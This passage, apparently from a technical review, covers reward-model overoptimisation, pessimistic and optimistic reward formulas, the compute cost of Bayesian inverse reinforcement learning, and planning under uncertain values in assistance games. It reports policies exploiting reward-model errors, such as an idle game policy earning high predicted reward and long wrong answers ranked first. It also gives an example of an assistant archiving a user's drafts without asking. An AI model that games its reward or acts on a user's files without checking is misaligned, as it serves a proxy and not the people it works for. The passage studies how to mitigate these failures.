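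Larger reward models had a smaller c, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. A drift penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not increase the true reward at a given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model. Leaving out that model therefore does not avoid the problem.

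Recent experiments show the same pattern. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested best-of-n on problems with known answers, so they did not need a gold model. Drawing more samples used more computation but eventually lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics, from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% with 512 samples. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

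In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* by Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), a small language model learned to summarise posts, and a larger model judged its summaries against human ones. The starting model won 25.6% of comparisons. After reinforcement learning, the win rate rose to 40.2% with a drift penalty but fell to 7.2% without one.

Ono and colleagues found that true reward in a similar summarising task peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed while the estimated reward kept rising. Whether training improved the model overall depended on the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered one model's win rate against reference answers from 37.8% to 26.9% on a benchmark of general instructions, but it raised the win rate of a model of the same size from 27.3% to 66.9% on summaries, despite the reward model's errors.

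A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts how well it withstands optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that act as judges, comparing two stories and writing a verdict instead of scoring each story. Some judges reasoned in writing before the verdict, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold evaluator on human-written stories. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, those that answered at once produced the higher peak rating from the gold evaluator in seven of eight settings. With one reasoning judge, the writing model's Elo rating from the gold evaluator peaked at 803 and ended at 501. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means that the evaluator would prefer the peak version to the final one about 85% of the time.

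The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less certain than the decline. The gold evaluator answered at once, as did the judges that did best, so it may share their biases. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the answer-at-once side only 42 times. In one setting, 94% of the stories that this side produced at its peak opened with the same line. A gold model can miss such flaws, so experiments that rely on one may understate over-optimisation.

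Aouad and colleagues ask how much optimisation a given amount of evidence can support. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × sqrt(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of that many normal draws can only be so good. Optimisation beyond that limit has nothing further to gain from the data.

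They tested how peak reward depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak closely followed the square root of log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The theoretical model also implies that K should grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, this means that the number of sampled responses should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. A developer who increases search without collecting more comparisons soon passes the point where more search helps.

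### Lowering the reward where the estimate is uncertain

A system that keeps several possible rewards for each response can resist over-optimisation by lowering a response's reward when those values are widely spread. This is called pessimism. Researchers have proposed several rules for it, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives them from a single formula.

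The derivation uses an imaginary opponent who changes the probabilities of the possible rewards to make a response look as bad as possible, but is penalised for departing from the system's beliefs. Let p_i be the probability that the system assigns to reward r_i, and q_i the probability that the opponent chooses.

1. The opponent minimises the expected reward plus the charge, which is b times the KL divergence of q from p:

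   sum of q_i × r_i + b × sum of q_i × log(q_i/p_i)

2. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one reward to another makes no difference. This means that r_i + b × log(q_i/p_i) has the same value for every i, so

   q_i = p_i × exp(-r_i/b) / C

   where C = E[exp(-r/b)] makes the probabilities add up to one.

3. Taking logarithms gives b × log(q_i/p_i) = -r_i - b × log C.

4. Putting this into the expression in step 1 cancels the expected rewards and leaves only -b × log C.

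The pessimistic reward is therefore

-b log E[exp(-r/b)]

When b is very large, the opponent cannot afford to change anything and the result is the mean. When b approaches 0, changes cost nothing, so the opponent puts all the probability on the lowest reward and the result is the worst case. If the possible rewards follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(-r/b)] equals exp(-μ/b + σ²/(2b²)), and the formula becomes

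μ - σ²/(2b)

This is the common rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues set b equal to the strength of the drift penalty for simplicity, but note that the two have different roles and can take different values.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it -3. The mean is 1 and the sample variance is about 4.44.

| b | Exact pessimistic reward | Gaussian form |
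|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | -1.42 | -1.22 |
| 0.5 | -2.20 | -3.44 |
| 0.1 | -2.84 | -21.22 |

At b = 1, the opponent raises the combined weight of the two critical models from 20% to 97%. A second response that all ten models score 0.5 would rank below this one on the mean but above it under either pessimistic form.

At b = 0.5 the Gaussian form gives -3.44, which is lower than any model's score. A bell curve with this variance extends far below -3, so the formula includes scores lower than any the models gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian form for small groups of models, because a single low score can largely determine the exact formula's result when b is small. With only five models, however, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

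Both forms depend on the models disagreeing. If all ten gave the padded response an 8, its pessimistic reward would also be 8. A later section covers experiments with ensembles that show how often this happens.

### Rewarding uncertainty to encourage exploration

Reversing the signs in the formula gives an optimistic reward:

b log E[exp(r/b)]

This is never lower than the mean, and it rises with uncertainty. For the response on which the ten models disagree, it is 1.78 at b = 1, while the mean is 1. Hahami and colleagues derive it by assuming that a response's probability of success is proportional to exp(r/b) and averaging over the possible rewards. Because the exponential grows steeply, high possible rewards raise that average more than low ones reduce it. The bonus for uncertainty comes from the assumed link between reward and success, so a system that only maximises expected reward would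 use the mean.

Optimism suits exploration because the system can learn from the result. If a person will judge the disputed response, a bad result uses up only one judgement, which also corrects the reward models, and a good result identifies a kind of response worth using again. A pessimistic system would avoid the response, so the two critical models' error might never be corrected. Optimism is more dangerous in the final stage of training against a fixed reward model, because there are no new judgements to correct the score of an overrated response.

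Yu and colleagues adapted a method for encouraging exploration to penalise unfamiliar responses instead. In the original method, a small network learns to predict another network's output, and large prediction errors mark unfamiliar situations that a learning system should visit. Yu and colleagues trained the small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from each response's score. On grade-school mathematics with 512 samples, accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 71.5% for the reward model alone. One long wrong answer that the reward model had ranked first of 1,000 dropped to 996th.

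### What pessimism costs

A pessimistic system cannot distinguish bad unfamiliar responses from good ones. Suppose a familiar response has a mean reward of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 2. At b = 1, the Gaussian form scores them at about 1.4 and 1, so the system picks the familiar response. If its probabilities are accurate, this choice lowers the average reward by 1.5. Pessimism is easier to justify when a mistake would be very harmful, or when search has probably inflated the mean.

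The method of Yu and colleagues has this weakness because it measures familiarity rather than quality, so a correct answer in an unusual format would receive the same penalty as a wrong one. On the harder reasoning tasks, with 512 samples, choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model gave 22.1% accuracy. Combining familiarity with the reward model gave 11.0%, and the reward model alone gave 1.7%. Familiarity helped there because the reward model was so misleading. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method, which keeps the chosen responses statistically close to the model's usual output, for rejecting better responses that are only slightly unfamiliar.

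The ordinary drift penalty is a crude form of pessimism, since it discourages every large departure from the starting model, whether or not the reward estimate is uncertain there. Xu and colleagues tried to replace it by making the reward model pessimistic. They repeatedly found the summaries that the model scored highest and lowered those scores relative to ordinary summaries, while keeping its predictions consistent with the human comparisons. A policy trained on this reward model without a drift penalty won 40.8% of comparisons at a KL divergence of 114, and adding the penalty reduced this to 36.0%. Good policies can therefore exist far from the starting model, where a strong drift penalty would exclude them. But the practical gain was small, because the ordinary reward model with a drift penalty had already reached 40.2%.

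Pessimism also reduces the uncertainty to a single number for each outcome, which takes little compute to use in training but gives the system no reason to ask a question. In the shared-drive example, the exact formula with b = 10 gives a value of about -44 for deleting the drafts, 4.2 for archiving them and 0 for leaving them alone. An assistant that stores only these numbers avoids the disastrous deletion, but it archives the drafts without asking, as the assistant with the posterior mean does.

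## What does it cost to learn and store a distribution over values?

An AI system needs a distribution over reward functions to be cautious, defer or ask useful questions. Computing one can take anywhere from five minutes on a laptop to a century on a graphics processor (GPU) with the most literal method. Most of the difference is due to the kind of evidence the system uses. To infer values from somebody's behaviour, it has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it considers. It doesn't have to do this when it learns from comparisons between finished responses, and the amount of computation then depends on how much of the reward model the distribution covers.

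### Why inferring values from behaviour is expensive

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced, calculates how probable each candidate reward function makes an expert's recorded actions. It assumes that the expert usually picks good actions but sometimes slips. In situation s, the probability of action a is proportional to

exp(α × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a), the Q-value, is the total reward from taking action a and then following the best plan, with later rewards counting for less. The constant α measures how reliably the expert picks the best action.

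Suppose a courier at a junction turns left. One customer is three steps away on the left and another is one step away on the right. Each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, and α is 1. If the left customer is worth 10 and the right one 5, the Q-values are 7.29 and 4.5, so the courier turns left with probability 0.94. If the left customer is worth 6 and the right one still 5, the Q-values are 4.37 and 4.5, and the probability falls to 0.47.

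These Q-values are easy to find because each road has one destination. In a whole city, changing one customer's value can change the best route from every junction, so each candidate reward function needs its own plan.

There are far too many reward functions to list, so the method samples them with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It starts from one reward function, changes it slightly and compares the posterior probabilities of the two versions. If the new version is more probable, the method moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new version's posterior probability divided by the old one's. After enough steps, it visits each region of reward functions in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Every step requires the Q-values of a new version.

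Ramachandran and Amir reduced this computation by starting from the best plan for the previous candidate. A small change in the rewards usually changes the plan only slightly, so a few rounds of correction are enough. This works when a program can list every situation, as on a small grid. A video game has too many to list, and finding its Q-values usually means training a neural network for hours. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it "completely untenable" to repeat such training thousands of times. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, estimate that one sample for an Atari game takes more than 10 hours on a GPU. At 10 hours each, 100,000 samples would take one GPU about 114 years.

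### Working backwards from plans to rewards

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the calculation. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q-values and then works out which reward function they imply:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) - γ × (average over the next situations of the highest Q-value there)

The discount γ is 0.9 in the courier example. Calculating Q-values from rewards requires finding the best plan, but recovering rewards from Q-values takes one subtraction for each situation and action. The program can then use the Q-values to calculate the probability of the expert's actions and the rewards to calculate the prior probability.

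The reversed calculation also makes it easy to compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which the posterior probability rises fastest. The sampler can use it to take long steps that still land on probable candidates. Bajgar and colleagues timed three methods on grids where an agent moves one square at a time. The times below are in seconds per effective sample, the time needed to gather as much information as one independent draw.

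| Method | 9 squares | 36 squares | 144 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk (the 2007 method) | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, gradients made sampling about 13 times faster, and the reversal made it a further 24 times faster. Drawing a thousand effective samples would take 68 hours with PolicyWalk and 13 minutes with ValueWalk.

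ValueWalk is still slow on harder problems. On three simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, training took between 2 and 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for Chan and van der Schaar's method. But ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to reach the expert's level.

A system that learns by asking may have to repeat this computation after each answer. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reran its sampler from scratch after each new demonstration. The paper also tried a faster method that doesn't use sampling, but found that method's uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing which demonstration to request next.

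### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

That faster method was a form of variational inference, which fits a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, to the posterior by adjusting its centre and width. AVRIL, the method of Chan and van der Schaar, trains one network to output a mean and a variance for the reward in each situation, and another to output Q-values. A penalty keeps the two consistent. Both networks learn at the same time, so AVRIL doesn't have to solve a separate planning problem for each candidate reward function. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that if MCMC would need N samples, AVRIL is roughly N times faster.

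However, AVRIL keeps only one estimate of the Q-values, which ties the reward distribution to a single plan and makes it too narrow. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested AVRIL on 100 random grids. AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of squares. On one nine-square grid, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five squares where accurate sampling gave 40 to 64. The result also depended heavily on the penalty's strength. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced nearly every distribution to a point, and lowering it to 0.1 returned them almost to the prior.

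Their own method, QVIRL, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the Q-values, including how they vary together, and derives the rewards by the same subtraction as ValueWalk. The highest of several uncertain Q-values does not follow a bell curve, so QVIRL approximates its distribution with a bell curve of roughly the same mean and variance. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of squares. It also learned two Atari games from raw screen images, scoring 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for a leading method that keeps only a point estimate. The Atari tests measured game scores and predictions of the expert's actions, so they do not show whether the reward intervals were accurate.

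Researchers had already applied inverse reinforcement learning to route planning in Google Maps and to vehicles in heavy traffic, but Bajgar and colleagues note that this work generally learned only a point estimate. The Bayesian methods of the time could handle only small problems, or lost much of the uncertainty when scaled up to larger ones. Limited computing power was therefore probably one reason researchers in this field discarded uncertainty.

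### Replacing demonstrations with comparisons

Brown and colleagues reduced the computation needed for sampling by using a different kind of evidence. Their method, Bayesian REX, learns from rankings of recorded attempts at a task. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each ranking of two recordings from their total rewards, and adding up the rewards in a finished recording requires no planning.

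The method also trains a network to describe each screen by 64 numbers, freezes that network, and keeps a distribution only over the 64 weights that turn the description into a reward. A recording's total reward is then the 64 weights multiplied by the sum of its screen descriptions, and the program needs to calculate each sum only once.

With 12 recordings of 1,000 screens each, testing 100,000 versions of the whole network would take 1.2 billion passes through it. Using stored sums reduces this to 12,000 passes and about 77 million multiplications. Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop without using its GPU. At four bytes per weight, the samples occupy about 26 MB.

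The posterior samples made it possible to detect a policy that exploited errors in the learned reward. In the shooting game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had an average predicted reward of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four policies that played the game. The idle policy kept the game running until it timed out, so a small predicted reward at each step could add up. But at the 5th percentile of the posterior, the idle policy's reward was -1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best playing policy. The idle policy's real score was 0, but a system with only the posterior mean would have preferred it.

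In Breakout, however, the policy with the best real score had a 5th percentile of -370, below even an idle policy. It played far better than anything in the ranked recordings, so they gave too little evidence to rule out that it was bad. After Brown and colleagues added one recording of each policy to the ranking, the good policy's 5th percentile rose to 289 and the idle policy's fell to -13.5. Correcting the excessive pessimism took two more recordings and a few minutes of computing.

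Bayesian REX treats its 64-number description as certain, so its distribution leaves out uncertainty about which features the network should extract. The method also needs rankings, so when Brown and colleagues gave it only optimal demonstrations on small grids, it had to generate its own comparisons. With more than five demonstrations, it did significantly worse than standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

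### The cost for a language reward model

Developers of language models already collect comparisons between responses, so they can calculate the probability of this evidence without planning. The computation and memory they need depend on the size of the network. Processing one token, which is a word or part of a word, takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. A reward model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 trillion operations to score a response of 1,000 tokens. At 16 bits per weight, it occupies 14 GB.

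The table compares this with four ways of keeping some uncertainty. It leaves out the prompt and smaller costs, and uses an assumed backbone output of 4,096 numbers per response and 20 million weights per LoRA adapter.

| Design | Memory for weights | Operations per response |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 14 GB | 14 trillion |
| Five separate models | 70 GB | 70 trillion |
| Five LoRA adapters on one stored model | 14.2 GB | about 70 trillion |
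| Five linear heads on one backbone | 14 GB | 14 trillion |
| One model with a last-layer covariance matrix | 14.07 GB | 14 trillion |

LoRA adapters save memory but little computation. Each adapter changes calculations inside the backbone, so the response must pass through the network once per adapter. Linear heads come after the backbone, so they can share a single pass.

The last row is a Laplace approximation that covers only the weights of the head. Its covariance matrix records how uncertain each weight is and how errors in different weights go together. If z is the list of 4,096 numbers that describes a response and Σ is the matrix, the variance of the reward is

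z^T Σ z

The matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, and takes up 67 MB at four bytes each. The calculation needs about 34 million operations, which is 2.4 millionths of the number needed for the pass through the model. When the matrix is fitted to 60,000 comparisons, adding up their contributions takes about 2 trillion operations, fewer than scoring one response. The developer also has to run the training responses through the finished backbone again.

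A covariance matrix for all 7 billion weights would take about 200 million terabytes. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) therefore restricts the approximation to the head, which has about 512 parameters in the paper's model. The method adds the approximation after ordinary training, without changing the network. Later sections discuss whether such a narrow distribution is accurate enough to be useful.

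Measured times agree with this arithmetic. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, timed reward models with 1.1 billion parameters on the same GPU. Scoring a batch of 32 responses took 382 milliseconds with one model and 1,544 milliseconds with an ensemble of four, or 4.04 times as long. Training took about one hour for the single model and four hours for the ensemble.

To avoid this overhead, Fu and Xue train a model with several alternative sets of internal weights, called experts, then average the experts into one ordinary network. Training takes about two hours, and scoring is as fast as with a single model. In their comparison, the version trained with six active experts led to better responses than the four-model ensemble's average score, winning 22.0% of comparisons, losing 17.6% and tying the rest. But the merged network outputs only one score, so disagreement can no longer be measured as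 a sign of uncertainty.

### Total compute and waiting time

Five reward models need five times the computation of one, but running them in parallel adds more to hardware and electricity use than to time. Fu and Xue's timings imply a speed of about 96 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one 7-billion-parameter model scores a response in about 0.15 seconds. Five models take 0.73 seconds if they share one GPU, and still about 0.15 seconds if each has its own.

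In training, total compute matters most because no user is waiting for any single score. The relative cost of an ensemble depends on the size of the policy. If the policy and the reward model both have 7 billion parameters, a 1,000-token response takes roughly:

- 14 trillion operations to write
- 42 trillion to update the policy
- 14 trillion to compare with the starting model for the drift penalty
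- 14 trillion to score

Four more reward models add 56 trillion operations to this total of 84 trillion, an increase of 67%. For a policy with 70 billion parameters, the same four models would add only 8%. The increase in training time is usually smaller still, because generating a response one token at a time uses a GPU less efficiently than scoring a finished one.

In chat, the reward model normally does not run, so its uncertainty adds no delay. The reward model does run if the system writes several responses and uses it to pick the best. Scoring 16 responses with five reward models takes 80 passes, or about 12 seconds on one GPU, and the user cannot start reading until the scoring is finished. Waiting time is the main limit here, and a company can reduce it by buying more GPUs.

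A robot is less able to use either solution. If it adjusts its movements 50 times a second, it has 20 milliseconds for each decision, and its battery limits how many processors it can carry. Even one pass through a 7-billion-parameter model would take too long. Small networks can keep a distribution within this limit, as ValueWalk did when it needed less than a millisecond per step after hours of training. It is harder to handle a person correcting the robot in the middle of a task, because the robot cannot stop for two hours to draw new samples. Planning under the resulting uncertainty takes further computation, which the next section covers.

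### What developers use in practice

Published recipes for training language models turn judgements of a response into a single reward. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models describes three sources of reward for general tasks: fixed rules, a language model that checks responses against a reference answer, and a reward model that gives a scalar score based on human preferences. In Moonshot AI's 2025 recipe for Kimi K2, the model judges its own responses against rubrics (written lists of criteria). DeepSeek's 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 describes a judge model with a separate rubric for each prompt. None of these recipes includes a distribution over reward functions. Companies that do not release their models' weights publish less about their training and may do something different.

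A rubric makes the reward easier to inspect, but its criteria and weights are still one guess about what people value. A judge model may give a different verdict when it runs again, but this shows inconsistency under one rubric, not how probable other rubrics are. When fixed rules score tasks such as arithmetic, there is little uncertainty about values to keep, because a program can check the answers.

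In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues still described the standard pipeline as using a fixed scalar from a learned reward model. But the original 2017 method for deep reinforcement learning from human preferences represented uncertainty with an ensemble of reward models. As Cercola and colleagues recount, it used disagreement among the models to choose which comparisons to show people. The 2017 paper reported that this worsened performance on some tasks, so the benefit of using uncertainty was in doubt from the beginning.

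### Is cost the reason?

Some researchers avoid ensembles because of the computation they require. Fu and Xue merge their experts to avoid the overhead, and Cercola and colleagues chose the Laplace approximation partly because ensembles need a lot of computation. *RewardUQ* tested LoRA ensembles and a method based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the methods' computing requirements. It tested its two less computationally demanding methods, which add only small heads to a fixed backbone, on models of up to 32 billion.

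Limits on computation cannot explain why developers also leave out the methods that need the least of it. A last-layer covariance matrix increases the computation for each score by a few millionths, and five linear heads increase it by even less, so a company that can train a language model has enough compute for either. Three other explanations fit better.

One obstacle is a lack of tools and guidance. Common training software takes one number per response, so a developer who keeps a distribution has to decide how to use it and write extra code. *RewardUQ* found that most earlier studies had adopted a single method without systematically comparing alternatives, and it released a software package to make such comparisons easier. In its tests, no method was best in every setting. This obstacle is shrinking, since Cercola and colleagues report that their approximation works with existing training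 libraries.

Unproven benefit is probably a stronger reason. *RewardUQ* measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates but, by design, did not test whether they improve a trained policy. Where researchers have trained policies, the gains have sometimes been small. In the summarising experiment by Xu and colleagues, a pessimistic reward model did barely better than an ordinary one with a drift penalty. A developer who already uses a drift penalty may reasonably doubt that a distribution is worth the effort. The Beam Rider result points the other way, but it comes from a video game with 12 recordings, a much smaller scale than that at which companies train language models.

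Developers may also discard uncertainty partly out of habit, though this is harder to show. The usual test of a reward model counts how often it picks the response people preferred, and recording uncertainty doesn't improve that score. Developers who choose reward models by this measure have little reason to add a covariance matrix, even one that needs almost no extra compute or memory.

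## Why is planning with uncertain values costly, and which shortcuts work?

A posterior over reward functions can be easy to store but still take an enormous amount of computation to use. In the shared-drive example, the assistant needed only a few multiplications to choose once among four options. Planning becomes much harder when an assistant acts many times and learns something about the user after each action, because it has to consider what it might know later as well as what it might do.

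### Planning over future beliefs

A system that knows the reward function can treat its task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the best action depends only on the current situation, called the state, and the time left. It can work backwards, finding the best last action in every state, then the best second-to-last action, and so on. This takes on the order of K^4 operations with at most K states, K actions and K steps (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*). For K = 100, that is 100 million operations, which a laptop can do in about a second.

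If the reward function is hidden, the right action also depends on what the system has seen so far. The task is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the system must infer part of the state. The posterior over the hidden part, which this literature calls the belief, summarises everything relevant in the system's history, so the system can plan as if its belief were part of the state. Asking the user a question doesn't change the shared drive, but it updates the assistant's belief so that the assistant can choose better. A planner that leaves out future beliefs does not count this benefit.

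Planning with uncertain values takes more computation partly because a plan has to specify an action for every sequence of observations. With four actions and two possible observations after each, there are 4 possible plans for one step, 64 for two steps, 16,384 for three and about 1.1 billion for four. Researchers call this growth the curse of history.

The planner can instead calculate the best action for each belief on a grid, but the number of beliefs grows rapidly with the number of reward functions, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. If the planner considers only probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, there are 66 possible beliefs over three reward functions, 92,378 over ten and about 20 million over twenty.

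### What the hardness results prove

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved how hard these planning problems are in the worst case. When the state is visible, an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. When the state is partly hidden and the number of steps is limited, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If the system observes nothing, the problem is NP-complete, which is probably easier. Much of the difficulty thus comes from preparing for everything the system might learn.

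They also showed that, even with unlimited computation beforehand, a system most likely cannot in general follow an optimal plan using only polynomial time and memory while it acts.

Later results showed the limits of some obvious shortcuts. Dobson and colleagues list proofs that finding a nearly optimal plan is also hard in the worst case. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that searching only for plans with a short description makes the problem easier than PSPACE-complete, but still at least as hard as NP-complete. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether some plan reaches a given reward in tasks with no fixed end.

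These results all concern the hardest cases of a general problem, so a fast method may still exist for the cases that matter. The PSPACE results also do not prove that the hardest cases need exponential time. Most researchers expect that some PSPACE problems have no polynomial-time solution, but nobody has proved it.

Helping somebody with a hidden goal is a special case of a POMDP in which the goal never changes and everything else is visible. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, proved that it is still PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. Their proof turns a logical formula, made of many conditions on yes-or-no variables, into an assistance task. The user secretly picks one condition as the goal. The user and the assistant then take turns setting variables, with the user choosing at random, and the assistant earns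 1 if the secret condition holds at the end. The assistant can be sure of this reward only if it has a strategy that satisfies every condition whatever the user does. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

Fern and colleagues call the resulting tasks "quite pathological", because the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. In everyday assistance, people's actions usually reveal their goals.

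### When ordinary behaviour reveals the goal

Fern and colleagues then studied tasks where the user is competent without help, accepts any useful help and loses nothing from useless help. An example is an assistant that offers shortcuts to folders. A simple rule works well in these tasks. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that the user's actions have not ruled out, and offers the help that suits the goals with the highest combined prior probability.

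Each rejected offer removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the offer suited goals holding at least half of that probability, the rejection rules out all of those goals. If it suited goals holding less than half, the action the user took instead suited goals holding no more than that, and only those goals remain. With 1,000 equally likely folders, the assistant can make at most nine wrong offers, however long the task.

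An assistant following this rule never plans to gather information. It doesn't need to, because the user reveals the goal anyway and a wrong offer does no harm. Neither condition holds for an assistant that might delete files permanently. Fern and colleagues expect that an assistant able to ask questions would need a small amount of lookahead.

Some planning methods assume that each observation is informative about the hidden state. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich et al., 2022) gave a fast method for near-optimal planning under one such assumption. Dobson and colleagues extended the result to a weaker assumption, that some procedure can guess the hidden state from the latest observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. If ρ is 0.2, the probability that 21 guesses in a row are all wrong is below 1%. The planner gets no signal of which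 guesses were right, but it can store a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. This takes far less space than a grid over all beliefs.

The planning time is then quasipolynomial: it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. With K = 1,000, a typical quasipolynomial, K^(log K), is about 10^21, whereas 2^K is about 10^301. Despite this huge theoretical improvement, planning can still be far too slow in practice. The assumption also fits poorly when there are many possible hidden values. If a user has 20 possible actions and 1,000 possible goals, ρ can be at most 0.02, because 20 actions cannot single out 1,000 goals. The exponent in the planning time is proportional to 1/ρ, so a small ρ makes planning much slower.

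### Turning an assistance game into a POMDP

The methods above assume that the user's behaviour does not depend on the assistant's plans. In an assistance game, the user may also choose an action partly to inform the assistant. The right inference from that action depends on the user's strategy, and the user's best strategy depends on what the assistant will infer, so the inference and the strategy have to be worked out together.

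Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how earlier work turned this game into a POMDP with a single planner. The planner does not know the goal. At each step it picks an action for the robot and a decision rule for the person, which lists what the person would do under each possible goal. If the person has A_H actions, the robot has A_R actions and there are G goals, the number of choices at each step is

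A_H^G × A_R

The number of choices grows exponentially with the number of goals because the rule needs a separate entry for each goal. If the human and the AI each have three actions, there are 27 choices with two goals and about 10 billion with 20.

Malik and colleagues removed the exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows the goal. The planner works backwards, so when it considers a step, it already has a plan for how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions. It can therefore calculate the person's best action for each goal directly, without trying any other decision rule. The planner then only has to choose among the robot's A_R actions, and Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting plan is still optimal. The method also works for a person who makes mistakes, provided the planner knows how likely the person is to take each action given its value.

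They tested the change on a cooking game in which a person and a robot add ingredients to make a dish that only the person knows. With two ingredients, the person and the robot each have three possible actions, including doing nothing.

| Possible recipes | Choices per step before the change | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | ran out of memory | 0.16 s |
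| 6 | 2,187 | ran out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times faster. With three ingredients, the old method did not finish within two hours, while the new one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues also combined the change with an approximate method that randomly simulates possible futures, which let them handle a version with about 10 billion states.

In the solutions, the person's actions helped teach the robot which dish to make. In one version, a person who wants soup adds tomatoes, which only the soup needs many of, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste a turn if the person were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that the goal is not soup. The pair made the right dish every time, while a robot that assumed the person was acting alone failed in up to half of the games.

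This success depends partly on people behaving as the solution assumes. When simulated people did not teach, the robots trained on the game succeeded only about 70% of the time, and about 40% if the people also made errors. Even with the change, the planner still has to solve a POMDP over the robot's beliefs, so the curses of history and dimensionality remain.

### Assuming that uncertainty will soon vanish

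A much cheaper shortcut, known as QMDP, avoids planning over beliefs altogether. For each possible goal, the system calculates the value of each action as if it knew that goal, which only requires solving an ordinary MDP. It then averages these values using its posterior:

value of a = p1 × Q1(a) + p2 × Q2(a) + ...

Here p1 is the probability of the first goal and Q1(a) is the Q-value of action a under that goal. The formula accounts for uncertainty about the next action but assumes that all uncertainty disappears immediately afterwards.

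In the shared-drive example, an assistant using QMDP would avoid deleting the drafts, like the assistant that used the posterior mean. But QMDP gives no value to gathering information. Suppose the assistant can also wait one step before deciding. Under QMDP, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the method assumes the assistant will know by then what the user wants. Asking is worth only 7 because of the interruption penalty, so the assistant waits. If the user does nothing, the assistant's posterior stays the same, so it waits again and may never ask.

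QMDP works best when information arrives regardless of what the system does, as in the folder example. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) examines a related case, in which a system has a fixed probability of learning its true objective at every step. Its actions cannot speed this up, so it can solve an ordinary MDP to find the best plan for the period before it learns the objective.

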